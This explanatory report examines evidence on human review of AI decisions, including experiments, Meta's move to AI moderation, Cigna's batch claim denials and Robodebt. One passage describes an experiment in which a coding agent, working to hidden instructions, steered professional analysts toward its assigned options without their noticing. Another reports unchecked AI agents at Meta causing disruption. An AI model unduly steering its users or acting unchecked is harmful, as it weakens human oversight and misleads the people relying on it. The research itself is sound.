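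Hedges' g lets researchers compare experiments that scored performance in different ways. It divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread, and includes a slight correction for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of -0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points, which researchers usually call a small effect.

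People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64). So an organisation can truthfully report that AI improved its reviewers' work, even though the AI would have done better without them.

The average also combines opposite effects. When people were better than the AI alone, the two together outperformed either one (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = -0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study that had the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy.

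| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could spot fake reviews only slightly better than chance had no reliable way to tell which of the AI's answers to reject, while people who were good at identifying birds could use the AI's good suggestions and reject the bad ones.

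The insurer therefore needs to know whether its handlers or its AI are better at each kind of claim. The AI may be better at matching an invoice to a policy but worse than a handler at judging whether an odd story about a burst pipe makes sense. AI has improved greatly since mid-2023, so if the pattern still holds, a human reviewer now lowers accuracy in more tasks than when these experiments took place.

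The average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Most of the experiments used tasks and software that researchers had built for the study. About 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose between fixed options, and in these the human-AI combination did worse (g = -0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the average was positive (g = 0.19) but not significantly different from zero.

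Most of the experiments also tested the same arrangement, in which the AI answers the whole problem and a person makes the final decision. Only three divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but far too uncertain to rely on (g = 0.22, 95% confidence interval -0.42 to 0.87).

### Reviewers who never find out whether they were right

The participants in most of these experiments had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) went back through all 74 papers and found that a typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and didn't tell them the right answer after each decision. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any conditions with this kind of outcome feedback.

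Berger and colleagues compared results with and without feedback, and the difference was clearest in experiments where the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = -0.31, 95% credible interval -0.48 to -0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.3), but the interval ran from -0.18 to 0.48, so combining people and AI might have made no difference or even done harm. They interpret this as a sign that feedback teaches people when an explanation is reliable. Without feedback, a fluent explanation of a wrong answer can be as persuasive as an explanation of a right one.

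The evidence is correlational, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. No study randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, and only 24 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations, compared with 148 from conditions with explanations alone. The studies that gave feedback may have used tasks that were easier to learn. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how it worked and several rounds of using it. But the same article gives examples of successful oversight, including child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice.

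Feedback could also strengthen the case for fewer reviewers. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, participants learned over time to side with a better-performing AI when they had useful information about it. A handler who has correctly learned to agree with the AI on nearly every claim adds little to its decisions.

Reviewers at the insurer get little useful feedback because few wrong refusals are appealed. The sample audits could provide that feedback if the auditors told each handler which of their decisions were mistakes. Audits would then improve case review as well as offer an alternative to it.

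### Radiologists with a more accurate machine

Radiologists have expertise, professional standards and much to lose from a mistake, so they should be better reviewers than the online volunteers in many experiments. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the image and sometimes also saw the AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

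The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the patient with the condition about 85% of the time. Combining its estimates perfectly with a radiologist's would have raised this to 88%. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own moved 18.3% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not significantly improve and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion.

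The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI improved radiologists' decisions when it was confident that a condition was absent and worsened them when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues found two errors that together fit this pattern. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the two estimates as independent, although both were based on the same X-ray.

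An insurance handler could make the second error when assessing a photograph of a stained ceiling. Suppose the handler starts out thinking that storm damage and an old leak are equally likely, and the stain makes storm damage three times as likely as a leak. The handler now puts the chance of storm damage at 75%. The AI examines the same stain and also estimates 75%. If the handler treats this as a second piece of evidence, they multiply the odds by three again, reach nine to one, and feel 90% sure, even though they have learned nothing new about the ceiling.

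*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reports that when a person and an AI use much of the same evidence, a stronger AI can lower the accuracy of a person who double-counts that evidence. In the Wharton discussion, Moehring says a slightly weaker AI may help more if it is trained on information the person doesn't have. A company that buys the model with the best test score may therefore not get the one that helps its reviewers most.

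Agarwal and colleagues, economists who had found no average benefit from AI assistance, then calculated who should decide each case, counting a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. They concluded that the AI or the radiologist should usually decide alone, unless people learn to combine the evidence better. For one of the conditions, the AI should handle nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. But if a missed diagnosis is costly enough, even this argument for automation has radiologists taking part in about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate.

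Other analyses qualify these results without overturning them. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) studies the same 227 radiologists with a different measure of accuracy and finds an average gain from AI of 0.52 percentage points. Among radiologists who were equally good at judging their own certainty, the less accurate ones gained more. The AI in the experiment was an image classifier from 2019, and a newer system that could read the clinical notes would reduce the radiologists' advantage.

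Radiologists do disagree with AI in practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists at a large hospital system. The radiologists agreed with the AI on 97% of the scans where it found no clot, but on 84% of those where it found one. In the first year, they rejected 30% of the clots it detected. These rates don't measure how often the radiologists were right to disagree.

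### Professionals who receive discriminatory advice

Another reason to keep a human reviewer is fairness, since a person might refuse to follow a biased machine. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if the person they chose performed well.

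About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" AI that considered both, favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, because the professionals' own preferences still affected their choices.

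Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, the participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The outcomes were still not fair, because the participants overruled the AI partly to suit their own preferences.

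The professionals in the experiment knew about the bias and still failed to cancel it out. But the researchers paid them for picking high performers and did not ask them to prevent discrimination, so the results may reflect the incentives as much as their ability to correct bias. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether decisions had been correct.

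EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends that organisations continuously monitor the results of AI-assisted decisions and give decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Any single choice between two applicants looks defensible, and the researchers could see the discrimination only by analysing thousands of choices together, which an individual reviewer cannot do.

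### Experts working with a current AI agent

Newer AI agents do much of the work before an expert reviews it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) questions the usual assumption that experts still make "the decisions that matter". It is based on a trial reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, in which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts about an hour to work out whether an advisory programme for farms was worth expanding. Each analyst worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8.

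The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each, such as how to measure a farm's productivity. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

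The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The agent also favoured one side of the final recommendation, to expand the programme or end it, but this had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Its influence seems to have come mostly through the analysis, so a manager who checked only the conclusion would have missed most of it. An exploratory calculation could predict 82% of the recommendations from the coin flips behind the four earlier choices and the final one, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

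Both options were defensible, so the analysts weren't wrong to agree, and the trial doesn't show that they would have missed an error. Herdağdelen and colleagues also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. But the trial does show a weakness in asking reviewers whether they used their own judgment, because a handler could sincerely say yes after adopting the AI's reading of every photograph.

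*An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026) tests whether a run of good advice makes people less careful. Some people in leadership roles received two pieces of helpful AI advice before everyone received a misleading recommendation to keep funding a failing project. Data collection ended in September with 102 eligible leaders, about half the planned number, and Rønning has not yet posted results.

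### Where a reviewer still helps

The experiments most strongly support human decisions where the person is better at the task than the AI or knows something it doesn't. They also suggest that people should concentrate on cases where the AI is uncertain, and that organisations should tell them how their decisions turned out. A reviewer who has the same evidence as a more accurate AI, gets no feedback and rarely encounters an error will probably add little, and may make the AI's decisions worse.

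The insurer could therefore let the AI pay small, clear claims and could audit a sample of them. Claims that depend on a doubtful photograph could go to a handler who decides without seeing the AI's recommendation. Such a handler could also take claims where a phone call might explain something missing from the file, because the call gives the handler information the AI lacks, as clinical history did for the radiologists. The insurer would still have to test this division on its own claims, since the radiologists' results come from a different job and an older AI.

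A customer whose insurance claim is refused may reasonably want, as well as an accurate decision, to know the reasons, to answer them, and to be heard by someone with the power to change the decision, even if the answer stays the same. A good appeal offers all of this, while a handler who silently approves the refusal in thirty seconds offers none of it. An insurer with a good appeals process could therefore employ fewer reviewers and still listen to its customers better.

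Someone also has to answer for how the system works. Amazon's approach holds the person who deployed the agent responsible, which is fairer than blaming the last employee to click "approve", as happens in Elish's moral crumple zone. At the insurer, responsibility should fall on whoever sets the AI's limits and the number of staff. Removing the reviewers would then remove a convenient person to blame, but only if the insurer named the responsible manager before anything went wrong.

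Average accuracy can also hide who suffers the errors. Suppose two AI systems each get 400 of 10,000 claims wrong, making both 96% accurate. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other wrongly refuses 400 of the 500 claims from customers who write in poor English. A handler with 70 files a day would see three or four of those customers' claims and might not notice a pattern. An audit of 300 claims would include about 15 of them, with about 12 wrong refusals, and an auditor who compared groups could spot the problem within a day.

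Audits and appeals still depend on people who can judge a claim without the AI's help. Prasanna Tambe, who hosted the Wharton discussion, suggested periodically taking AI away from workers to maintain their skills. An insurer that dismisses most of its handlers can probably run good audits for a few years with the experts it keeps. After that it will need new auditors, but it will have few jobs left where people could learn to assess claims.

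## What happened when organisations cut the people who check

The imaginary insurer could test its handlers and its AI on old claims before deciding how many handlers to keep. Real organisations have often made this decision under pressure from budgets, competitors or ministers, and some of their reasons appear in leaked documents, court filings and a public inquiry.

Headlines about AI replacing people can refer to lost jobs, lost oversight or both, and an organisation can lose either without the other.

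### Meta's risk reviews

Until 2025, engineers at Meta could not release a new feature on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp without approval from the company's human risk assessors. The assessors considered whether the feature might invade users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content.

That May, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported, based on internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies risks and sets requirements. The team then checks its own compliance with those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team generally decides whether to request a human review.

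Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff the change would "simplify decision-making". Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that it audits the AI's decisions on projects no person has assessed. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

NPR's account focuses on speed and barely mentions reviewers' salaries. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch products, and it was competing with TikTok, OpenAI and Snap. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have no incentive to put privacy first. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta now lets product teams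 decide whether to ask for a human review, even though a review would delay their launches.

This supports a broader version of the argument about incentives, in which the incentive is to avoid delay. It doesn't show that Meta's products became more dangerous. The former employees who warned of greater risks gave no figures for how many problems the assessors used to catch. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought AI could cut duplicated work if people kept checking the systems.

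Meta left decisions about products and data for users in the European Union with its Irish headquarters. The EU's stricter rules for online platforms may explain the exception. If so, Meta was willing to accept slower reviews where a regulator might require them.

### Half the moderators' work in a few months

Content moderators check what users post. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would give more of this work to AI and less to outside companies. Bloomberg (2026) named Accenture as one of those companies in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*. Meta promised that "people will remain at the center of our approach". It said it would keep people for its most serious decisions, such as appeals against account closures and reports to the police, and would deploy an AI system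 only after seeing it consistently outperform existing methods.

In early tests, the AI had found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. It also caught 5,000 attempted scams a day that no team had found. When Meta tried one system more widely, views of ads containing scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

By June, the Financial Times was reporting that large language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review. Meta planned to have AI handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars a year and that Meta mainly wanted the money for AI investments.

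Meta denied this and said it aimed to improve moderation. In its tests since March, the new systems made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

Cutting moderators would pay for very little of Meta's AI spending. The company plans to spend at least $130 billion on chips and other infrastructure this year, according to TechSpot, so saving $3 billion, for example, would cover about 2% of that. Most finance chiefs would still want to save that much.

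In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the move to AI had been "a mess". They said some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They also said the AI struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now found it harder to get a wrongful removal reversed. Meta rejected the criticism, repeated its figures of 13% and 10%, and pointed out that users can appeal.

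Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose human reviewers and the AI judge the same posts and wrongly remove these numbers of them, all invented:

| Language of the post | Human reviewers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 600 |
| Other languages | 200 | 270 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but people who post in other languages suffer 35% more of them.

The number of wrongly removed posts that stay down also depends on appeals. If staff restore half of the 1,000 posts that human reviewers wrongly removed, 500 stay down. If a smaller team restores only a quarter of the AI's 870, about 650 stay down, even though the AI made fewer mistakes at first. To know whether it can manage with fewer people, a company therefore has to count the mistakes left after appeal in each language.

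Still, Meta used fewer reviewers and its measured results improved, as we would expect from the experiments wherever the AI is better than the person checking it. Its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier methods covered about 80 languages. Some of the jobs AI is taking over consist of looking at graphic material all day, which is a good reason to automate them even if accuracy stays the same.

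### Project OT and the layoffs that didn't happen

While Meta was replacing moderators, its executives were planning to shrink much of the rest of the company. In January 2026 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and senior colleagues devised Project OT (Organization Transformation). Under the plan, AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of staff would supervise the agents.

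Katie Paul's investigation for Reuters, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), found that executives had explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, in a restructuring planned for two rounds, in May and November. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, Meta confirmed the figure but said that it came from scenarios for certain teams and that Meta had never intended to cut 60% of the whole company.

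Arise News' *Meta's AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave* reports that Meta described Project OT as a year-long effort to reduce costs, restructure teams and move employees to priorities such as producing training data. People familiar with the plan told Reuters that Meta meant to spend some of the savings on large pay packages for top AI engineers. Earlier, sources had said that layoffs would help offset the cost of AI infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026). People can therefore lose their jobs because their employer needs money for AI infrastructure, even if AI does none of their work.

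On 19 May, hours before the first round of layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs the next day, roughly 10% of its staff, and moved 7,000 people into AI roles that week. Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind, but it described several pressures. Employees were in revolt, partly over a plan to record their keystrokes and mouse clicks as training data for AI agents. Some investors were asking what Meta had to show for its spending, and internal data suggested the agents were not raising productivity as much as executives had hoped.

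In a June post, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, reported that changes to the code of the company's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, but new or upgraded features that reached users had risen only 36%. Zuckerberg can't have read that post in May, though earlier data may have shown a similar pattern. In March, infrastructure teams had warned of reliability problems, and an April post described unchecked AI agents causing disruption on a scale that people were unlikely to cause. Serious incidents, such as service failures and possible data leaks, were 40% more frequent than a year earlier, and staff spent 70% more time dealing with them. Meta declined to comment on these figures.

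Project OT was a plan to cut workers, but it could also have weakened oversight without anyone deciding to. A rise of 220% means 3.2 times as many code changes, so if the same engineers review them all, each change gets less than a third of the attention it got before. Some of Meta's engineering units had also lost up to 30% of their staff to transfers and layoffs by the end of May. A 30% loss would reduce the attention to just over a fifth. AI tools can do some of the reviewing, so the actual drop in attention may be smaller.

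Managers also had less time for each person. One new AI unit reportedly had up to 50 employees for each manager (Paul and Babu, 2026, *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift*). Zuckerberg promised in June to scale back such wide responsibilities for managers.

In July, Zuckerberg told staff that AI agents had not progressed as quickly as expected over the previous four months, but he still expected benefits within three to six months. He has ruled out further company-wide layoffs only for 2026. Meta could return to the plan if the agents improve on that schedule.

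### A doctor's signature every 1.2 seconds

The evidence that money shaped the review is much more direct at Cigna, an American health insurer. Its health plans required a medical director, a doctor on the company's staff, to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Many states also require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum revealed how Cigna's doctors reviewed some of these claims. A system called PxDx, for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. Claims that didn't match went to a doctor in batches, and the doctor could reject a whole batch with an electronic signature, without opening any patient's file.

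Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, whereas six minutes per claim would have taken 30,000 hours. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months. The doctors had the skill to judge the claims, but without the time or the files they could review them in name only.

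Cigna had hired Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, to help find savings, and his team created PxDx. Refusing a claim could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time, so it made more sense to pay for cheap tests until PxDx lowered the cost of refusing. Muney told ProPublica that requiring doctors to review each refusal would mean hiring many more of them, and that the formula had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars".

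In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated in an internal presentation that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Cigna acknowledged in the presentation that this would create "a negative customer experience", but it added the test. Another document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. Cutting review was profitable for the imaginary insurer when the same share of errors came back to it.

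Before the change, Cigna paid for all of these nerve tests without looking at the files, so it had no careful review to cut. The doctor's signature did not protect patients. In practice, it let Cigna refuse claims that it would otherwise have paid. Those patients would have been better off with a fully automated system that approved every claim.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was one of the few who kept appealing. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed he had a deficiency, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

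Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests and that, because the review comes after treatment, patients do not lose care. Muney said the system identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. Many refusals may have been correct, but Cigna has not published an error rate. ProPublica later reported that a congressional letter to Cigna cited a reversal rate of about 80%, but that rate was for requests for approval before treatment, so it can't be used to tell how often PxDx was wrong.

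Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that its doctors denied thousands of claims "without meaningful medical review". Cigna says PxDx uses neither AI nor an algorithm and that the lawsuits misunderstand how it works.

Judge Dale Drozd ruled in March 2025 that three plaintiffs could not claim PxDx had harmed them, because Cigna's evidence indicated that it had not used the system to refuse their insurance claims. But Drozd allowed the allegation that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members, writing that the plan's wording did not let an algorithm decide even if "a medical director pushes the button" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents for the two remaining named plaintiffs, according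 to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

### Robodebt

Governments also face pressure to save money. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used data-matching and a simple formula rather than AI. Previously, when someone's tax records didn't match the income they had reported while claiming benefits, welfare staff investigated, for instance by asking the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the welfare agency wrote to the person and left them to explain the difference. If they didn't answer, or couldn't find payslips from years earlier, the system could divide their annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the result.

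Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their income for the year was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Applying that average to the fortnights when they earned nothing makes it look as if they hid earnings from the agency. A caseworker with the payslips could see the mistake within minutes.

In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had included it in the 2015 budget to save more than A$1 billion, although government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this use of averaging did not comply with social security law. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after people challenged their debts in court, and later repaid more than A$700 million. Scott Morrison, who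 was social services minister when the scheme entered the budget and prime minister when it ended, apologised in 2020 for any hurt or harm but later rejected the Commission's findings against him.

The government had promised savings, and human checks made them harder to achieve. Investigating each mismatch took staff time, and some investigations found that the person owed nothing. With averaging, the government avoided the expense of investigating but also no longer found out which people owed nothing.

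### Companies that brought people back

Ford relied heavily on automated quality systems and was disappointed with the results. Charles Poon, its vice-president of vehicle hardware engineering, admitted that the company was wrong to think introducing AI would be enough to produce a high-quality product, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*.

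Over three years, Ford put about 350 veteran engineers to work on quality. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that some had worked at Ford before and others came from suppliers. GoAuto reports that the figure also includes promotions, so the 350 were not all former employees whom Ford had dismissed and then rehired. The engineers run compulsory weekly design reviews, train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that perform badly.

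Ford kept its AI inspection as well. More than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants check details such as hose and electrical connections, and alert a worker who can correct a fault before the part moves on. The worker then has a specific connection to check, which is easier than watching a system that usually works.

Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2026 survey of initial quality. The company credits a culture change that emphasised human workers, but it also improved its AI tools, so the engineers' share of the gain is unclear. It still expected more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs this year, although it said these costs lag behind improvements in design. Overconfidence in the technology seems enough to explain why Ford automated its checks, and nothing in its account suggests that it did so to save on wages.

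In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a much smaller cut, eliminating 45 customer service jobs because, it said, an AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Meanwhile, the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones, according to *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026). It reversed the cuts and admitted that its assessment had been flawed. Even a reduction of 2,000 calls a week would be only about nine calls per working day for each job cut.

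The bank cut employees who answered customers, not people who checked an AI's decisions. But Illingworth argues that employers count what the software produces and overlook the problems that people were preventing, a mistake that can lead them to cut either kind of job.

### What executives tell surveys

Companies that make headlines by cutting or rehiring staff may not be typical. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found little evidence that AI would reduce total employment in the near term. Larger companies expected AI to reduce their headcount, while smaller ones expected modest growth. Executives also perceived bigger productivity gains than the researchers could measure, perhaps because revenue takes time to reflect them.

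In the same survey, 44% of finance chiefs planned some AI-related job cuts in 2026, according to *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026). The researchers calculated that this would amount to about 502,000 US jobs, or 0.4% of the total. Employers publicly attributed about 55,000 layoffs to AI in 2025. The "9x" in the headline is therefore the ratio of a projection from private answers to a count of public announcements, and some of the increase may come from greater candour in the survey.

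Many employers act before they know what AI can do for them. *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a Return on AI Institute survey of 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. Almost 60% of their organisations had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of gains, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use. The institute describes a roughly thirtyfold gap, but this exaggerates the difference because it compares any reduction or freeze with large cuts alone. Scaled Agile, a vendor, helped produce the study.

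Organisations that cut jobs because of AI seem to regret it fairly often. Illingworth cites an April 2025 Orgvue survey in which 39% of business leaders had made people redundant because of AI. Some 55% of those leaders, or about one in five of all those surveyed, admitted they had made wrong decisions. In a June 2026 Robert Half survey, 32% of US hiring managers had rehired for a role they had cut because of AI.

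These figures cover jobs in general and do not count separately the lost jobs that involved checking AI. A hiring freeze can also weaken oversight, without any layoffs and without anyone approving a cut in review. If two of the insurer's fifteen handlers retire and it does not replace them, the others must check the same 600 refusals a day, and the time for each falls from about ten and a half minutes to nine.

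### Cost and its rivals

Meta may plausibly be using fewer moderators because AI does the job better, as it did in Meta's tests. Better AI can't explain Cigna's bulk refusals, which relied on a list, or Robodebt, which relied on an averaging formula, since neither method could take account of an individual's circumstances. In languages where the AI does worse than people, Meta would keep its reviewers if it put quality first, but cut them too if it put savings first. The staff complaints about other languages are weak evidence that savings came first, because they come from a few anonymous employees, who can't establish how Meta allocates reviewers around the world.

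Some employers may also use AI to explain cuts they would have made anyway. A chief executive who says AI has made workers unnecessary is likely to impress investors more than one who admits hiring too many. The hiring freezes are consistent with this, because they often came before any measured gain. But executives may also have frozen hiring because they honestly overestimated how much AI had raised productivity.

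Competition best explains what happened to Meta's risk reviews, where delay seems to have mattered more than pay. It adds to the pressure of incentives, because a month's delay does more harm when a rival may launch first. But the remedy may be different. A company that cuts review to save wages might keep it if reviewing became cheaper, while one that fears losing a race might need to know that its rivals must wait too. Robodebt had no rivals or shareholders, so checks can disappear without competition or a profit motive.

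Internal documents tend to become public after something has gone wrong, so known cases probably overstate how often cutting checkers causes harm. If an insurer improved its AI, dismissed half its reviewers and then refused fewer valid claims, nobody would have much reason to sue it or leak its presentations. The cut would have been justified even if the insurer had made it to save money.

Organisations can also bring checkers back when they have to pay for their own mistakes. By mid-2024 recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year, and Commonwealth Bank had to pay staff overtime to answer calls. Cigna, by contrast, expected 95% of patients to accept a refusal, and by 2023 it had been using PxDx for more than a decade. The people affected by Robodebt's errors often had no old payslips or money for a lawyer, and the government kept averaging their incomes until some of them took it to court.

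## Whether law can make human review real

Ford and Commonwealth Bank brought people back after mistakes became expensive for the companies. Where organisations don't bear the cost of their mistakes, lawmakers can try to give them another reason to keep people involved. They can require a person to take part in a decision, define what counts as taking part, or make the organisation prove that its review was real and pay for its errors. The first requirement is the easiest to meet without real review, because a ten-second approval would satisfy it.

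### Requiring a person

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

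An insurer that wants to refuse claims lawfully can therefore involve a person in every refusal, or it can try to fit one of the exceptions and offer a human appeal. For the first option, guidance that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 requires more than a token gesture, although the word "solely" might suggest that any involvement is enough. The reviewer must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidance sets no minimum time for the review.

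The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to applicants with poor scores. The ruling makes it harder to escape Article 22 by passing a score to someone who nearly always follows it, but the court did not specify how often they must follow it for Article 22 to apply.

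Courts have also looked at what reviewers do. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the deactivations, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. The drivers had to sue to get that finding, and few people would sue over a refused claim for something as small as a ruined carpet.

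California's legislature was more specific about health insurance. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide that care isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. State regulators can inspect the tool.

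Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files. Doctors who did that under SB 1120 would struggle to show that they had considered each patient's medical history, as the law requires. But the law sets no minimum review time, so a doctor who opened each file for twenty seconds could argue that they had complied. There appears to be no published study of whether the law has changed how long doctors spend on a case or how often they refuse care.

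### What the EU AI Act requires of developers and deployers

The GDPR covers decisions about people, regardless of the technology used to make them. The EU AI Act regulates particular AI systems. For those it classes as high-risk, it divides responsibility for human oversight between the developer (Article 14) and the deployer (Article 26).

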